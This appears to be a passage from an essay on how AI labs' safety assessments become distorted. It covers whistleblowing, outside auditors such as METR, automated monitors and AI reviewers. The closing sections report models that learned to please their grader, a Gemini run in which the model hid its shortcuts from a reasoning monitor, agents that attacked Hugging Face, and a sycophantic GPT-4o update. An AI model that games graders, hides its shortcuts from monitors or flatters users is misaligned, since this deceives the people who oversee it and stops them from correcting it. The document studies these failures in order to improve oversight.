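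Staff also have to know about a channel and trust it. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another insider expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and such retaliation is difficult to prove.

Internal review groups can review risks without waiting for an employee to complain. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but only 50% for the group's power to challenge management, because leaders can decide without it. Anthropic scored 25% on power to challenge management, and seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less.

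More companies may soon have such groups. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by December 31, but faces no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. An internal team could bypass several levels of editing if it reads the evaluators' notes and reports to the board, but it might just add another level if it reports to the executive in charge of the launch.

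### How developers compare

Two published ratings cover speaking up, and they disagree sharply about some companies:

| Developer | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Written commitments on speaking up (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 90% |
| Google | 5.6 | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 25% |
| Meta | 4.7 | 10% or less |
| xAI | 1.0 | 75% |

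Google does much better in the first column because the Future of Life Institute counted its answers to a private questionnaire, while Stelling and colleagues assessed only published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI a high score because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, but the company has no public policy with the details the institute was looking for. Individual scores can also be doubtful. For example, the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it.

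Stelling and colleagues rated Nvidia highest on risk culture, at 75%, for commitments such as interviewing engineers about early signs of risk and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI received 50%, and eight of the twelve developers received 10% or less.

A company can have a good policy and a poor record. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, who faces fines of $50,000 per breach. They also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records did not match their policies. The reviewers' evidence ended in June 2026, before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

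The institute suggests a more direct measure, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The NRC, which has two dissent procedures, fell just short of 70% on a similar question in 2015. None of the nine developers in the index received points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works.

### Legal protection

California's frontier AI law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions, according to the Future of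 Life Institute.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. If an employer punishes someone who made a protected report, the employer has to prove it had another reason. The directive protects going to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the company or the authorities to act in time on an earlier report. OpenAI's policy summarizes these circumstances for its European staff.

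These laws should help an employee who knows that a manager removed a warning. The hypothetical employee who kept quiet about a minor worry did so because the risk of dismissal was 2.5%, and they would accept no more than 2%. If the law compensated them for half the loss, they would accept a risk of up to 4% and would speak up.

The law is much less help to an evaluator whose estimate has drifted from 20% to 5%. Both laws require the person reporting to have reasonable grounds to believe something is wrong, but this evaluator sincerely believes the model is safe. Even one who still has doubts may not think three near misses in twenty runs amount to a "specific and substantial danger".

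## Do outside auditors or automated assessment remove the bias?

An outside auditor has no bonus that depends on a launch and no colleagues at the company to disappoint. The auditor might still recognize three near misses that an internal evaluator has come to dismiss as flukes. But if the company can hire a different auditor next year, the current one also has a reason to work out which answer the company would welcome.

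### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of whether this matters is a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

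The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back and re-measured a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-measurements.

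The researchers also took measurements at factories under the old system to estimate what honest audits would have found. Auditors reported that 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%, so they missed almost nine in ten violators. Their readings clustered just below the limit, much like the accidental deaths that Chinese provinces reported just below their ceilings.

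Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They added the bonuses for accuracy later, but for every auditor in the reformed group, so the effect of the bonuses can be judged only by comparing years. Part of the improvement may also have come from better funding, because some auditors' fees under the old system were too low to pay for proper measurements. The reform did not work merely by bringing in more honest people, since some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly where the new terms applied.

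Random assignment should help even if every auditor is honest. In an invented example, five auditors, some habitually stricter than others, could assess the same AI model. Their risk scores average 6, which is the true risk, with a standard deviation of 2, and a score of 5 or more triggers stronger safeguards. Choosing the auditor by lottery would produce an average score of 6. A company that used past reports to choose the most lenient auditor would get an average of about 3.7 and avoid the safeguards, even though every auditor scored honestly. Paying the auditors from a central fund wouldn't prevent this if the company still chose among them.

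The trial is weaker evidence about sincere misjudgment. An auditor who records a legal reading for a smokestack well over the limit usually knows the reading is false or hasn't measured at all. Re-checks can deter that auditor, but an evaluator who believes the near misses were flukes doesn't expect a re-check to find anything. A second team could still catch the evaluator's mistake if it formed its own opinion before seeing the evaluator's.

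A second team also needs something it can measure. Engineers can return to a smokestack, and a lab's auditors can rerun the twenty attempts at breaking into a network, but the auditors can't re-measure whether a model would help a weapon-maker "significantly". Checking again therefore works best on the parts of an assessment that leave the least room for bias, as the forensic experts' scores suggested.

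### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR has published more about its terms of access than most outside evaluators, and they differ from both of the systems in Gujarat:

| What changed in Gujarat | The nearest equivalent for METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| A lottery matched auditors with factories | Anthropic chose METR, and METR agreed |
| A central fund paid the auditors | METR takes no payment, but needs Anthropic's permission to see confidential evidence |
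| A second team re-measured some readings | Outsiders can't check evidence that Anthropic has redacted |
| Accurate auditors earned more | Nobody can yet score an estimate of catastrophic risk |

METR doesn't depend on fees, so it avoids the most obvious pressure that the Gujarat auditors faced, which was that a factory could refuse to hire them again. But it does depend on labs for access, and a lab can decline to share its next confidential report.

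METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement for the review it published in May 2026. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, though METR could disclose any removal, and Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic used neither power. METR sent the company a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, then shared the original and updated versions on April 27. METR advised readers to use the original, which kept the criticism of the miscounted survey answer.

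A company's veto can influence a reviewer even if it is never used, because a reviewer who correctly guesses what the company will tolerate won't provoke it. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. But METR published its view that the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate, which a reviewer anxious to please is unlikely to have written. METR also said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. The companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined several developers together, had no right to approve the publication.

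The October 2026 review of Anthropic's next Risk Report still came under the older terms, including the veto. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They made only minor changes to it after feedback from Anthropic. They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public version.

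So an outsider who reads a fuller document can correct the impression left by a shorter one, but can't learn from that document alone what staff left out of it. If a team lead had already reduced three near misses to "some progress", Jurkovic and colleagues would have seen "some progress" too. Even in the May review, where METR could question the company, it received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five staff members whose answers had complicated the rule-out.

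Closer access could solve this. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access, to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and a workspace, but Anthropic could still require some redactions. Someone with that access might be able to compare an evaluator's first notes with the summary that reached the chief executive.

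METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows both the value and the limits of greater access. According to Brinsa, from August 12 to October 29 METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measures of training, and talked to the researchers who could explain them. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. METR could publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, but because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said the redacted details could help other labs go faster.

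Outside scrutiny can also lead companies to find their own mistakes, as when Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while assembling transcripts for METR. A company that knows an outsider will read its files has a reason to read them first, so a review probably achieves more than the number of errors in its published version suggests.

### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

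The last objection is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors for writing a report it dislikes.

Even supervisors with legal authority can become deferential. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why it had missed problems before the financial crisis. Beim's report found that the bank's supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw and that its staff were reluctant to speak up internally. Beim relied on interviews conducted after the crisis, so hindsight may have affected what people remembered. But the Fed's staff did not need the banks' permission to be there, so the deference must have had other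 sources, such as long contact with the same people and a workplace that valued consensus. A METR employee who spends months inside Anthropic could be influenced by the same kind of long contact.

METR's independence is hard to judge from its record so far. In its May, October and November reviews, it criticized Anthropic's evidence or reasoning but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. In November, it also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the risk really was low, an independent reviewer should have agreed each time, but a sympathetic reviewer might have agreed too. METR's independence will be easier to judge when it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe enough and a launch is at stake.

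### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research worked under tighter limits when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices, four more than planned. OpenAI invited the investigators back in early August to clarify how it had put its data together. After they pointed out that their set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again in the middle of the month to give them a fuller set.

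OpenAI chose the period the three investigators would examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists what the agreement excluded: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but not why the warnings of May and June had so little effect on the company, which was the more important question for understanding upward distortion.

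The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000 and used for the investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the hundred or so passages in their private report. They edited for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say the text notes any place where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions.

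In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. This is very close to anticipatory compliance, because nobody at OpenAI had to ask them to consider the company's reaction. Their motive was to protect future investigations, so they resemble the well-meaning adviser in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model more than a yes-man. Auditors who take no money from a company still face this pressure as long as their next investigation depends on an invitation.

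### Who will choose and pay the new auditors?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until December 31, 2026, to hire their outside auditors. Companies that hire their own auditors choose them and normally pay them, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The accord may still help at companies that have had no outside auditor. But the Gujarat factories all had auditors, who reported about one in eight violators.

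Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it has chosen as evaluators SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is talking to others, including Hugging Face. Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Accenture is so large that this may be a small part of its revenue, but a reader of its audit would still want to know about the relationship.

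Brundage and colleagues propose rules for such cases. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between lab and auditing jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. A new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board polices the accountants of US public companies. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several coauthors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they might benefit from more auditing, although many of these rules would also constrain them.

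They divide audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend for the leading labs in the near future, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out major deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Today's auditors therefore have to trust some of what the company tells them.

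The proposal for auditors to read governance records and interview staff is especially relevant to shading, because an auditor who tests only the finished model may learn that it is dangerous but not that a vice president deleted the evidence from a summary. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

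Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body other than management, can already request an outside review of a Risk Report and could choose the reviewer. It had not requested a review of the August report, according to thezvi, who thought it should at least do so next time.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, puts more weight on publishing what the auditor saw than on choosing the right auditor. If evaluators share their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with using an overly friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because most company claims are too vague to prove or disprove. An auditor can check a claim that a company ran a test thirty times, but has much less to check in a claim that a risk is "low".

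Publication would provide some of the checking that second measurements provided in Gujarat, because anyone could repeat the analysis. It would also conflict with redactions like those in METR's November assessment. Anthropic's reason for those redactions could be true and also convenient for the company.

### What happened when China automated its monitors

Another way to stop people from distorting a measurement is to have someone or something else report it. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu studied a large example in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Chinese officials were judged partly on air quality, and local governments had been able to interfere with the readings they sent to Beijing. The central government then introduced automatic monitors that transmitted their data directly.

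Cities switched to the new monitors on different dates. Turning on a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so an immediate jump in the figures points to earlier underreporting. Greenstone and colleagues made 654 before-and-after comparisons and found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The new equipment might have measured somewhat differently from the old, but a simple difference between instruments wouldn't explain why the underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that the old figures had misled them about their safety.

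Much of the benefit probably came from the direct connection, which left local officials no chance to edit the numbers. An AI lab could do the same by sending raw test results and security alerts to its board's safety committee, or to an auditor, at the same time as to managers. In the invented example, the chief executive's summary could still read "no clear evidence", but the committee or auditor would already know about the three near misses.

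Automation moves the opportunity for bias elsewhere. People still decide where to put a monitor, as OpenAI did when it watched its models' reasoning mainly in coding work. They also decide how to respond to an alert, and on June 27 the on-call staff let the test continue. They may also tamper with the equipment. In 2017, a Chinese court jailed several environmental officials in Xi'an for interfering with air monitors.

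A PM10 monitor also has the advantage of measuring a physical quantity. Software can count how often a model breaks into a test network, but someone has to decide whether that network resembles a real one, and the count doesn't show whether a failed run was a near miss.

### AI systems as assessors

An AI system can make judgments of that kind, and labs already use it for some of them because there is too much material for any team of people to read. In Anthropic's search for further hacking incidents, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 working years. Wijk and colleagues also had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of how dangerous misaligned Claude models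 might be.

An AI reviewer has no career to protect, but its training rewarded some answers over others, and the company whose risks it assesses usually chose those rewards. The GPT-4o update that flattered users showed how much rewarding a model for pleasing people can change its behavior. Training could also bias risk assessments if it teaches models more generally to give whatever answers are likely to score well.

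Højmark and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI testing group Apollo Research, looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader wanted.

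This result resembles the experiment in which workers moved toward the opinion of the manager who set their pay. It shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to please the grader, which is a reason to test an AI reviewer for bias before relying on it. It doesn't show that an AI reviewer would understate a danger to suit a lab, because the researchers studied one model without the safety training a released product would get, and they made the conflict between grader and user explicit.

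Training can also make a model's own account of its behavior less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a run in which the company accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the admissions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

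Managers who congratulate a team on its low accident count can make the same mistake. Google cites this run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, a policy that resembles aviation's protection for pilots who report their own errors. If an automated monitor depends on reading that reasoning, it will raise fewer alerts after a lab trains the worrying passages away, but the model may not be any safer.

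Using many AI reviewers reduces error less than it seems to, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy's estimate has an error variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of a thousand copies still has an error variance of just over 0.8. Averaging the estimates of five people whose errors are independent and have the same variance would reduce it to 0.2. Reviewers built by different companies would probably share fewer mistakes, though many models learn from similar data.

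A lab can test an AI reviewer for this bias by giving it the same logs twice, once with the launch date and the chief executive's opinion and once without, and comparing its risk estimates over hundreds of cases. This test is impossible with people, because a person can't forget the launch date and start again. If the estimates were consistently lower when the reviewer had that information, the lab would have measured the bias directly, and it could then keep such information out of the reviewer's instructions.

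The comparison would miss any bias that training had built into both answers. A model that had learned to understate its developer's risks might put the risk at 5% whether or not the prompt included the launch date, when a neutral reviewer would have said 20%. To detect that bias, the lab would need to compare the model's answers with an outside estimate, from people or from a model that somebody else had trained.
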